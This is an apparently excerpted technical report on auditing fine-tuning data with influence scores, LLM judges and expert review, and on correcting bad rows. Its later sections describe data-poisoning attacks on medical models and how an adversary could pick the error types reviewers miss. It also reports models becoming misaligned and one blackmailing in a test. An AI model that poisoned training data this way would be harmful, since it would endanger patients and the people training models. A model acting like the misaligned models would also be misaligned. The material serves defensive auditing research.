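The method depends heavily on the trusted set. If the trusted answer in the example were 3, every sign in the last column would reverse, and the method would mark the correct rows as harmful. An outdated guideline in the trusted set could similarly make it mark every up-to-date row on that topic as harmful.

The questions also have to cover the topics where errors matter. A question about blood pressure tablets may depend on quite different weights from a row about an infant's antibiotic. Their gradients then barely overlap, and the row gets a score near zero whether it is right or wrong.

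A trusted question that the pilot model already answers correctly and confidently is less useful as a query, because its gradient is small. It makes sense to run the pilot on the whole trusted set first and then trace the questions it gets wrong. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* does this for image classification, and its queries are the test images that the model misclassified.

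Adding up influence scores over the whole trusted set can hide a bad row. If a row raises the loss on one trusted answer by 0.75 and lowers it on three others by 0.25 each, its total score is zero. Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of combining influence scores, and simple addition did worst because of this cancellation. An auditor can avoid this by keeping a separate score for each topic and reading the most harmful rows on each.

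The loss on a trusted answer also reflects its style. A row might get a harmful score only because it is chatty and the trusted answer is terse. Since φ can be any smooth quantity, the auditor could instead use the contrast between a wrong answer and a right one. For the methotrexate row, that would be

φ = log p("day") − log p("week")

at the point where the two answers differ. Rows with a positive influence on this quantity push the model towards the dangerous answer. The contrast requires the auditor to know the likely mistake, but the pilot's own wrong answer usually supplies it.

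### EK-FAC and gradient similarity

The inverse Hessian is the hardest part of the formula to compute. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian alone would have about 280 trillion entries, making it impractical to store, let alone invert.

EK-FAC makes the calculation affordable by treating each layer separately and building its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For the layer above, each has about 17 million entries. An older method, K-FAC, stops there and assumes that the inputs and output gradients vary independently. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by finding the main directions of variation in each matrix and measuring how much the gradients really vary along each combination of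 directions. In symbols,

(G + λI)⁻¹v ≈ Q (Λ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀv

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, v is a gradient, Q contains the directions and Λ the measured variation. The computer expresses the gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by its variation plus λ, and converts the result back. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to bring influence functions to large language models.

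A cheaper approach leaves out the Hessian. When a model takes a training step on row z, its weights move by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on a query q then falls by η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, which dates from 2020, adds this up over saved copies of the model from different points in training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

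A positive TracIn score means the row helped, so the sign is opposite to that in the influence formula. Gradient similarity is a variant that divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which prevents rows with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

Paulo and colleagues computed gradient similarity on the final model only and compressed the gradients of each part of the network to 256 numbers. This method was much faster than EK-FAC, and filtering data with it changed the model's behaviour almost as effectively.

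### Tests on mislabelled data

Most tests of influence scores as error detectors use classification data in which researchers have changed some labels at random. Results on handwritten digits are very good. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* took images of fours and nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. At one threshold, the scores caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones.

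Natural errors in digits are also easy to find. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked a standard digit collection by self-influence without changing any labels, and judged 16 of the top 20 images mislabelled or ambiguous.

The chest X-ray test was much less successful. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative, then traced misclassified scans to the training data. The wrong labels had higher scores on average, but many correct labels also scored highly. The single example in the first section, where three of ten scans had wrong labels, was little better than chance.

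The researchers suggest two explanations. The model may not have learned the complicated images well, and they computed the Hessian only for its last layer. Both problems could affect a pilot on professional text, where a small model may not know enough medicine to learn how a right answer differs from a subtly wrong one.

Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, flipped 20% of the labels in several language tasks, fine-tuned a small language model with LoRA, and measured the AUC for separating wrong labels from right ones. The query was the average loss on separate validation data. Their method, Dropout, keeps a few randomly chosen numbers from each gradient and applies the full formula to those. The table shows averages over five runs.

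| Method | Paraphrases | Questions with answers | Duplicate questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full influence formula | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Dropout | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Dot product of gradients, no Hessian | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| LiSSA, an older approximation | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Leaving out the Hessian made detection clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and LiSSA did no better than chance on two of them. Paulo and colleagues found a much smaller gap between EK-FAC and gradient similarity, perhaps because they also corrected for gradient length. An auditor therefore can't assume that different approximations will work equally well.

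Even an AUC of 0.80 is modest when errors are rare. If the scores of wrong and correct rows follow bell curves of equal width, catching 75% of the errors would mean flagging about 30% of the correct rows. In the medical dataset, about 3,160 rows would be flagged and 225 of them would be wrong, a precision of 7%. The example check from the first section has a precision of 22% at the same recall.

Errors are harder to detect when they are rare or systematic. Myrtakis and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 1% to 30% and found that self-influence performed worse at the lower end. Part of that decline comes from their metric, F1, which depends on the error rate. Performance also dropped substantially when all the wrong labels were in one class, as the one-weight example would suggest.

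In another of their tests, self-influence scores from the first pass through the data identified every row of a rare class, but scores summed over all of training identified almost none. Those rows were unusual but not mislabelled, like a correct answer about a rare disease in a medical dataset. Early scores may therefore produce the same false alarms as a search for outliers.

All of these tests used labels, and most of the errors were random. A free-text answer with one wrong clause is harder to detect, because most of its gradient comes from correct words. The auditor therefore needs planted errors to measure what the scores catch in a particular dataset. These have to be added before the pilot run, since a row that the pilot never trained on didn't influence it.

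### Rows that cause misalignment

Paulo and colleagues used influence scores to find the rows that contribute most to emergent misalignment, which is a different task from finding wrong answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 rows of bad career advice. For the query, they had the model answer 44 general questions ten times each, had another model score every answer for alignment, and compared each score with the average for the same question. The query gradient therefore reflected the difference between good and bad answers, not features common to all of them, such as being in English.

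To test the scores, the researchers removed different parts of the data and retrained the model 12 times on each version, varying the starting values and row order. Removing the most influential fifth of the rows reduced misalignment, while removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost ten percentage points. WildGuard, the classifier of harmful text, was a weaker guide. Removing the rows it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised misalignment by only about two points.

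Every row in that dataset was bad, so a classifier that separates good advice from bad could do little to help. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard was better at telling the two apart, as the first section reported, and all of the fifth of the data it removed was bad advice, compared with about 96% for EK-FAC. Yet the models trained after EK-FAC filtering were slightly less misaligned. This is only a weak argument for influence scores when the bad rows are openly harmful, because the difference was small and WildGuard takes far less compute, since it needs no pilot run.

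A query about general misalignment will probably rank many subtle professional errors near the bottom. One of the most influential rows told a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommended a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. The second answer is bad advice, but it is much closer to an honest mistake. Influence also rose moderately with how overconfident and how clearly wrong a language model judged the advice to be.

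A low score doesn't make such rows safe. When the researchers trained only on the least influential fifth of the rows, the model still gave bad career advice almost 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them. An auditor who cares about wrong doses needs queries about doses, regardless of the misalignment scores.

The scores transferred only partly between models. On bad car advice, correlations between different models' rankings were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice some were negative. Scores from another model still helped filter OLMo's data, but generally less than OLMo's own scores did. Rankings were not clearly more similar within a model family than across families.

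An organisation that plans to fine-tune a large model can save money by computing influence scores on a small one, but the ranking may miss rows that matter to the large model. Running the pilot on the intended model with LoRA is safer if the organisation has access to its weights. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through a provider usually don't have the weights, so they have to run the pilot on an open model instead.

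### Concept Influence and its cost

Kowal and colleagues point out another weakness of the standard query. If the query is a single answer, the formula may favour rows that share that answer's vocabulary. They used influence scores to trace a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The scores pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

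An alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the query gradient with the gradient of a trait's strength in the model's activations. The behaviour is φ = v · a(x), where v is the direction for the trait and a(x) is the activations on a test prompt. For the revenge answer, the method pointed to data about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

The same formula leads to the projection difference described in the previous section. Let J be the matrix that shows how the activations change with the weights, and let g be the gradient of the row's loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule,

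influence = −vᵀ J(test) H⁻¹ J(row)ᵀ g

Kowal and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unscaled. They then do the same with the product of the two J matrices, and only −v · g remains. Finally, they note that −g points roughly from the activations for the model's own answer y′ towards those for the supplied answer y. Substituting that difference gives

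influence ≈ v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Dropping the model's own answer leaves the simple activation score v · a(x, y). Each simplification saves time but discards information about how training would change the weights, which may be why the simpler scores were less reliable on mathematics mistakes. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 rows and estimates the time for the 10,000 medical rows, assuming each row takes as long to process.

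| Method | Seconds per 1,000 rows | Time for 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 1,161 | 3.2 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 3.3 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 | 24 minutes |
| Simple activation score | 57 | 10 minutes |

The first two figures exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of time and memory, and none of the figures includes the pilot run. But at $2 an hour for a chip, even three hours of scoring costs less than $7, little more than an expert charges to read one row.

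The scores that take little compute can also do well on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, a few per cent of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained only on the 5% that the simple activation score ranked safest, the harmfulness score was 0.8, and the model did as well on an instruction-following test as the one trained on everything.

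Concept Influence needs a direction for the behaviour, and there is no known direction for "wrong about methotrexate", so for factual errors the auditor has to use the ordinary formula with trusted questions. The formula's bias toward shared vocabulary may help here, because the rows that taught the model a false dose probably name the drug. For the same reason, a standard keyword search, which is much simpler, may be enough. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which keyword search matched or beat influence methods at tracing facts to their training examples. If the pilot gives a wrong dose, the auditor should first search the dataset for the drug's name and read the matching rows.

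### Scores that change from run to run

Training involves chance, since the order of the rows and the starting values of any new weights are usually random. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the positions of two images in the training order. One image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Zhang and Amiri's results also varied between runs. With a larger LoRA adapter, their method's AUC on film reviews averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

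Influence scores can be steadier for language models. Paulo and colleagues report correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between the scores from different runs of the same model. If the random parts of the scores are independent, averaging three pilots would raise a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.92, but would take three times as much computation. The auditor could also prioritize rows that rank high in every run.

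Rows with the same average effect can still differ in how consistently they affect accuracy. Panda and colleagues give the example of two harmful rows. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the second raises it by one point, but only in one training run out of ten. An organisation that trains its model once would probably notice only the first.

Their method, f-INE, compares whole distributions of scores from a single training run. At many points in the run, it measures how similar the query gradient is to the gradient of a random batch that includes the row, and of one that doesn't. It then tests how easily a threshold can separate the two sets of measurements:

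μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here α is the share of batches with the row that fall on the wrong side of the threshold, β is the same share for batches without it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the threshold misclassifies half of each set, μ is 0 and the row has no detectable influence. If it misclassifies 10% of each, μ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. The final score is the μ with the largest absolute value across thresholds.

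Panda and colleagues tested this by adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a public fine-tuning set, and did the same with abortion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result and used ten test questions on each subject as queries. For Biden, the top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained over 60% of the biased rows, while the top fifth of the ranking from LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, contained 44%. The f-INE scores also varied 64% less between runs.

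On the medical dataset, the same performance would put about 180 of the 300 errors among the top 2,000 rows, raising the share of errors in what the experts read from 3% to 9%. But the researchers' test questions covered the same subject as the biased rows. An auditor who doesn't know which drugs the contractors got wrong would need questions on every drug in the dataset.

Greater stability also wouldn't make self-influence reliable on repeated mistakes. In the dataset with answers 1, 3, 3 and 3, every run would single out the correct row.

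### From a high score to a deletion

The formula describes a tiny change in a row's weight, but deleting the row is a much larger change. Zhu and Cangelosi trained image classifiers on 100 random halves of the data to test how well influence scores predict the results of retraining. The rank correlations between the predicted and actual outputs were only 0.43 to 0.50.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had even less success with deletion in language models. They studied how often four open models declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning rows predicted to most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it. Deleting these rows or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same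 to random rows.

Rewriting the answers in the selected rows changed the behaviour far more than deleting those rows did, and more than rewriting random rows. The influence scores had therefore identified rows that affected the behaviour, even though they predicted the effect of deletion poorly. Paulo and colleagues got clearer effects from deletion, but they removed a fifth of a dataset that contained only bad advice. A medical dataset with 3% errors is closer to the data Luo and colleagues used. An auditor should therefore use high influence scores to choose rows for an expert to read, and let the expert decide whether any should be deleted or rewritten.

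## Removing or correcting rows, and checking that it worked

After an expert reads a flagged row, their finding usually determines whether the auditor should keep, correct, re-source or delete it. Re-sourcing means getting a new answer to the same question from a different author, who doesn't see the old one.

| Expert's finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The answer is right | Keep it, however suspicious its score |
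| One fact is wrong | Correct that fact and leave the rest |
| The guideline has changed | Correct the row and search for others that rely on the old guideline |
| The whole answer is unsound, or its author makes many errors | Re-source it |
| The question lacks information | Add the missing facts, or rewrite the answer so that it asks for them |
| Specialists defend different answers | Keep it if it mentions the disagreement, otherwise add that |
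| Nobody available can establish the right answer | Delete it |

Deleting a false row is the quickest fix, but it can leave the dataset with nothing on a topic. Under the weighted-vote model from the second section, if one of three rows on a rare drug gives a false dose and the other two are right, deleting the false row works as well as correcting it. If the false row is the only one on the drug, deleting it leaves the fine-tuned model with whatever it learned in pretraining, which may be very little or the same misconception.

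Correction takes more expert time. At $100 an hour and six minutes per row, correcting the 225 errors found by the example check would cost $2,250.

### Evidence for correcting rows

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad rows with correcting them. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 6,849 rows of bad medical advice mixed with as many ordinary chats. He picked some of the bad rows at random and either deleted them or had another language model write correct answers to the same questions. With no rows changed, 28.5% of the trained model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The table gives averages over three training runs.

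| Share of bad rows treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clearer. Correcting rows also worked better than deleting them on a second model and on bad financial advice.

Correcting bad rows works better than deleting them partly because it leaves a smaller share of bad rows in the data. Deleting a quarter of the bad rows lowers their share from 50% to 43%, while correcting them lowers it to 37.5%. Epifano therefore tried deleting the bad rows and adding as many correct answers to new medical questions, which also gives 37.5%. Misalignment was then 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them had no clear benefit.

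Correcting a quarter of the bad rows also raised the average quality score on 200 medical questions kept out of training by 17.3 points out of 100. Deleting them instead raised it by 4.5. The bad rows contained harmful advice and made up half the data, so the benefit would be much smaller in a dataset where 3% of rows contain honest mistakes.

Ye and colleagues recalculated about half the training answers in MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical risk scores. Five copies of a language model calculated each score from the patient's note without seeing the original answer. The team accepted a new answer only if at least four copies agreed, and the model could decline to answer if the note lacked the necessary information.

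They then trained one model with rewards for matching the original answers and another with rewards for matching the new ones. The second model scored 13.5 percentage points higher on cases that physicians had calculated themselves. The physicians had focused on cases where the old and new answers differed most, so the gain on ordinary cases was probably smaller.

Corrections need checking as well. In the physicians' 50 cases, the new answers still disagreed with the physicians' answers 26% of the time. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that finds wrong image labels and proposes replacements. In a typical setting, it proposed the right replacement for 73% of the wrong labels. If 5% of the 225 medical corrections were wrong, the audit would put about 11 errors back into the data. A second expert should therefore read every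 correction to a dangerous row.

### Good rows lost through deletion

Deleting every row that the example check flags would also remove 776 correct rows. Losing them may do little harm if they are spread evenly across topics, but it would do more if they include most of the dataset's material on a new guideline.

*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces GoalCover, a tool for detecting such gaps. It divides a dataset's purpose into smaller goals, such as knowledge of cardiology, and has a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well each row supports each goal. The researchers took medical, legal and programming datasets, removed rows containing certain keywords, and compared the average ratings before and after. The table shows the medical and legal results.

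| Rows removed | Share of dataset removed | Goal | Rating before | Rating after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal: bills mentioning money | 75% | Preserving sums of money | 0.577 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Legal: bills about health | 53% | Health terminology | 0.232 | 0.022 | 91% |
| Medical: heart questions | 6% | Cardiology | 0.068 | 0.050 | 26% |
| Medical: drug questions | 10% | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.039 | 19% |

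Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ratings fell by an average of 25.6% for the targeted goals and 2.1% for other goals. However, the six targeted results in their table, including two for programming, average about 32%.

The researchers didn't train models on the reduced datasets, so both averages describe the data and not a model's ability. Removing health bills was almost certain to lower the rating for health terminology. The medical ratings were also very low from the start, so a fall of 26% was only 0.018 on the scale. The experiment shows that GoalCover can detect a gap, but not how much the gap would harm a trained model.

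In a separate experiment, a smaller dataset produced a better model. The researchers used GoalCover to cut a dataset for summarising financial reports from 9,216 rows to the 4,375 that best matched the goal. A model trained on the smaller set scored 4.12 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for one trained on the original set.

An auditor can find the worst gaps by counting the rows on each topic before and after deletion. If a check wrongly flags 20% of correct rows, deleting everything it flags would remove about six of the 32 correct answers on infant doses.

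### Comparing with random removal

To learn whether cleaning improved the model, the auditor has to retrain it on the cleaned data and test it again. The auditor should compare the result with both the original model and a model trained on the original data with the same number of rows removed at random, because removing any rows changes the amount of training and the topics it covers.

Li and colleagues compared removing flagged images with removing the same number at random, using image classifiers whose training data had between about 5% and 60% wrong labels. Removing the flagged images raised accuracy in all 22 settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average, while random removal changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. The comparison can also reveal a failure, as when the filter Chen and colleagues tested did worse than random deletion for one of their models.

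The random rows removed as a control should come from the same topics as the flagged rows, in the same proportions. If most of the flagged rows give drug doses and the random rows don't, the cleaned dataset loses many more dose rows than the control, and that loss can mask the benefit of removing errors. Keeping the number of training steps constant, as Epifano did, prevents the smaller datasets from getting less training. When the auditor corrects rows instead of deleting them, the control is to have the same author rewrite an equal number of random rows.

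### Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, compared several ways of choosing which rows to remove. They mixed 6,000 rows of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, and the model trained on this mixture became misaligned. They then used each method to rank all 12,000 rows, removed the top 6,000, and retrained.

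Most of the methods are variants of those in earlier sections. The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each row against a written description of the behaviour. The probe was trained on model-written examples with and without the behaviour. The activation score measured whether fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on a row in the same direction as it did on questions that bring out the behaviour.

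The researchers asked each retrained model eight general questions, 100 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Rows removed by | Bad rows caught | Ordinary rows lost | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Activation score | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.7% |
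| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0% |
| Known source of each row | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Misalignment was only 1.7 percentage points lower after EK-FAC removal than after random removal. It fell from 18.7% to 12.2% with EK-FAC and to 13.9% with random removal. Half of the rows left after random removal were still bad, so that fall may be due to training on half as many rows.

The activation score caught fewer bad rows than EK-FAC, yet the model trained after filtering with it was half as misaligned as the one trained after filtering with EK-FAC. Paulo and colleagues found that bad rows differ in how much they contribute to misalignment, so the activation score may have caught more of the influential ones. That would be surprising, because EK-FAC is designed to estimate influence. The table gives only one result per method, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. Either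 way, the share of bad rows caught doesn't reliably predict how the retrained model will behave.

This was an easy test for a judge. All the bad rows were about finance and the ordinary chats covered general topics, so a filter for questions about money would have caught most of the bad rows. The advice was also openly risky. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar set of 6,000 financial rows as "subtly risky", but its examples include investing emergency savings in volatile assets and borrowing to speculate, which many people without financial training would recognise as dangerous.

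The bad rows also made up half the data. If the judge and the probe each kept the same recall and false positive rate on the medical dataset, the judge would flag 292 wrong rows and 264 correct ones, a precision of 53%. The probe would flag 229 wrong rows and about 2,290 correct ones, a precision of 9%. Both would probably do worse on subtle medical errors.

Misalignment tests can miss a small share of bad rows. The judge left 163 bad rows among 6,000, or 2.7%, and the retrained model still gave no misaligned answers. The medical dataset starts with 3% wrong rows, so a model trained on it would probably pass the same test even before the audit.

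### What the comparison costs

Retraining took most of the time and money in Rosser and Lee's project. Of the scoring methods they priced, the judge was the most expensive, and the probe was much cheaper. EK-FAC was the second most expensive, taking about two hours on eight chips, or roughly $32 at $2 per chip-hour.

Epifano found the judge far cheaper than influence scores. The judge cost a few dollars, while computing influence scores for 13,698 rows took about 12 hours on one chip, and checking the ranking took another 20 training runs. Rosser and Lee's judge had to score the roughly 25,000 rows of their main dataset, some of them very long, separately for each behaviour, which probably explains the difference.

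The auditor should train on each dataset more than once, because results vary by chance. Three runs each on the original data, the cleaned data and the random control make nine in total. This is practical for 10,000 short rows and a small model, but for a large model the auditor may have to run the comparison on a smaller one.

### Habits that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to seven habits that a model acquired from ordinary fine-tuning data, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 rows, removed the 10% or 25% that scored highest for a habit, and retrained the model.

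For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing random rows. Fewer than 0.2% of the rows contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use them less often. In one apparent success, a probe reduced references to ethical theories, but that training run produced a generally poor assistant. Removing the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold either.

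The likely reason is that the model had already learned most of these habits. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 went through a stage of training that included instructions and worked reasoning. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it only on programming problems, most of the habits still appeared. Fine-tuning may therefore have brought out the habits by prompting the model to act as an assistant. Refusal didn't increase after training on programming alone, so the model probably learned it from particular fine-tuning rows. Filtering was somewhat more effective when they started from an earlier version of OLMo 3 that hadn't gone through the extra training stage.

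Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a similar problem with Gemini 3 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model often doubted that the year was 2026. The researchers trained it on 10,000 prompts with answers from another Gemini model, and the doubt persisted. The doubt disappeared when they replaced the answers to 734 prompts that involved dates with answers from other models. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Replacing the answers to about 540 role-play prompts also removed a tendency to blackmail in an artificial test, but deleting the prompts did not.

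Despite these results, filtering may still work for factual errors. If the model knew nothing about a rare drug before fine-tuning, and three rows give a false dose, removing those rows removes the only source of the error. A popular misconception is more like the habits, because the model may have learned it in pretraining. In that case, deleting the rows that repeat it would not be enough, and the dataset would need rows with the right answer.

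### Traits passed on by the model that wrote the rows

Filtering by content can also fail when the harmful trait isn't visible in the text. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's writing on an unrelated subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also spread through numbers, code and written reasoning, even after filtering. According to Google DeepMind, the effect occurs when both models start from the same initial weights.

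Askin and colleagues tested whether stricter filtering would stop misalignment from spreading. They made a "teacher" model misaligned by training it on one kind of bad material, such as bad medical advice, and had it answer unrelated, harmless prompts. A language model removed every answer that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. The researchers then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining answers.

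With Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 52.1% of the time on average, and students fine-tuned on the filtered text did so 29.8% of the time. The students' rate was 39.9% with distillation, where they also learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token.

In another version of distillation, the student wrote the answers itself and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token. With Qwen3-14B, the researchers removed misaligned answers, 15–20% of the total, before they could affect training. The student still became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

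In a related experiment, students fine-tuned on the misaligned teachers' answers to mathematics problems gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Some mildly bad advice may have passed the filters, but that can't easily explain this result because mathematics leaves little room for bad advice.

None of this shows that a false dose can spread through rows that never mention the drug. Finding false statements in ordinary fine-tuning data still requires reading the rows. In distillation, however, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as the text, so a teacher that assigns a high probability to a false dose could pass on the error even if the written answer gives the right dose.

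The experiments are more useful for choosing who writes the rows and corrections. An organisation should know which model wrote each row and avoid any model that has shown broad misbehaviour, especially if it shares an origin with the model being trained. Choosing a model from another family isn't a complete safeguard. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Flash tended to take on the rates of date confusion and blackmail of whichever model had written its training answers, even when that model came from another company.

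### Testing whether the facts improved

Standard exams may not show the effects of cleaning. Every model in Epifano's main comparison scored within one percentage point of the original on sets of multiple-choice medical questions, although the quality scores for their written answers varied by more than 50 points out of 100.

A fall in misalignment is also poor evidence that medical answers have improved. Epifano added carefully written answers about subjects such as bicycles and home repairs to the bad medical data. This reduced misalignment about 64% as much as correcting a quarter of the bad medical rows did, but it did not measurably improve the medical answers.

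Random medical questions are not much better for checking a dataset with few errors. If 3% of questions concern a fact that is wrong in the data, a 200-question test contains about six such questions. Even if the model trained on the original data repeats the error on half of them and the model trained on the cleaned data repeats none, their scores differ by only about three questions.

A better test is to write a new question about each error the audit found. For example, after correcting the methotrexate row, the auditor could ask how many tablets a patient should take in a week. The questions should be worded differently from the training rows and put to all three versions of the model. An expert should then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Suppose the original model repeats 90 of the 225 errors, the random control repeats 85 and the cleaned model repeats 20.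 Cleaning then prevented about 65 more errors than random removal did. If the original model repeats only five, training hadn't taught it most of the errors.

The auditor should also ask the model about correct rows that the cleaning deleted, to check whether it has lost useful knowledge. Neither set of questions can reveal the 75 errors that the example check missed, because the auditor doesn't know which facts they concern. To estimate how many remain, experts have to read another random sample from the 8,999 rows that passed. With 75 errors in those rows, a sample of 500 would contain only about four, and reviewers with 60% recall would find two or three of them.

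## When the errors are planted on purpose

The recall figures so far come from searches for honest mistakes, or for planted errors that an auditor wrote to imitate them. These figures don't apply to poisoning, in which someone deliberately inserts harmful rows into training data. A contributor might do this to promote a product, discredit a treatment or damage the organisation.

An honest contractor's errors reflect what that contractor doesn't know. An adversary can make every error about one drug, one exception to a statute or one investment fund, and can choose the kind of error that reviewers miss most often. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 90% of wrong drugs but only 30% of wrong thresholds. If all the poisoned rows contain wrong thresholds, recall on those rows is 30%. For deliberate errors, an auditor should plan around the lowest recall measured on any kind of error. Even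 that figure may be too high, because the adversary may use a kind of error that the auditor never tested.

A deliberate error casts doubt on everything from the same source, while an honest mistake usually calls for correcting only one row. Intent is hard to prove, since an honest contractor can also repeat one misconception 40 times. But a tight cluster of dangerous errors from one contributor is reason enough to read all of that person's rows, even if the auditor can't tell whether the errors were deliberate.

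### Which assumptions fail

A random sample still gives a fair estimate of the error rate, because an adversary can't know which rows the auditor will draw. But a low error rate no longer implies a small effect. Suppose 50 of the 300 wrong medical rows are poisoned, and all 50 concern one drug. A sample of 500 rows would contain two or three of them on average. If reviewers catch 30% of such errors, they have a 47% chance of finding none. Any they do find will look like ordinary mistakes.

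Sampling by drug works better. If 80 rows mention the drug and 50 of them are poisoned, reviewers who read ten have about an 88% chance of catching at least one poisoned row, even if they spot only 30% of the errors they read. The auditor only needs to read some rows on each drug that could seriously hurt someone, without guessing which one an adversary would choose.

The two-list estimate assumes that reviewers miss different errors, so it can't reveal the poisoning if every poisoned row is of a kind that both doctors miss. Expert review also relies on honest reviewers, so contributors should never review their own rows or choose their reviewers. The auditor should assign reviewers at random.

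Deliberate errors can also come with persuasive reasons. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful medical answers with reasons for the advice. For example, an answer that discouraged vaccination included an explanation of how the vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness. An expert who looks up the right answer before reading the row is less likely to be persuaded by such reasoning.

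An LLM judge's measured recall is reliable only if contributors made their mistakes without regard to the judge. That is a reasonable assumption about a tired contractor but not about an adversary. The auditor should keep the choice of judge, its prompt and its threshold private, and give the judge reference texts that no contributor supplied.

Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at distinguishing clean answers from malicious ones. Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so GPT-4 probably labelled nearly every malicious answer as clean. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably do better, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a judge will detect malicious advice just because it is dangerous.

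Anomaly scores fail if 50 of the 80 rows on a drug repeat the same false claim, because the correct rows are then the unusual ones. A search for contradictions would still find the conflict, but an auditor who sided with the majority would delete the correct rows.

To find planted errors with influence scores, an auditor needs questions that cover the behaviour the adversary wants to change. The questions did in the f-INE test on a poisoned instruction set, but an adversary can plant errors about a drug that none of the auditor's questions mention.

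### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on how little false text could affect a model's medical answers. They put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to a US health agency's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025). The misinformation made up 0.001% of the data (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

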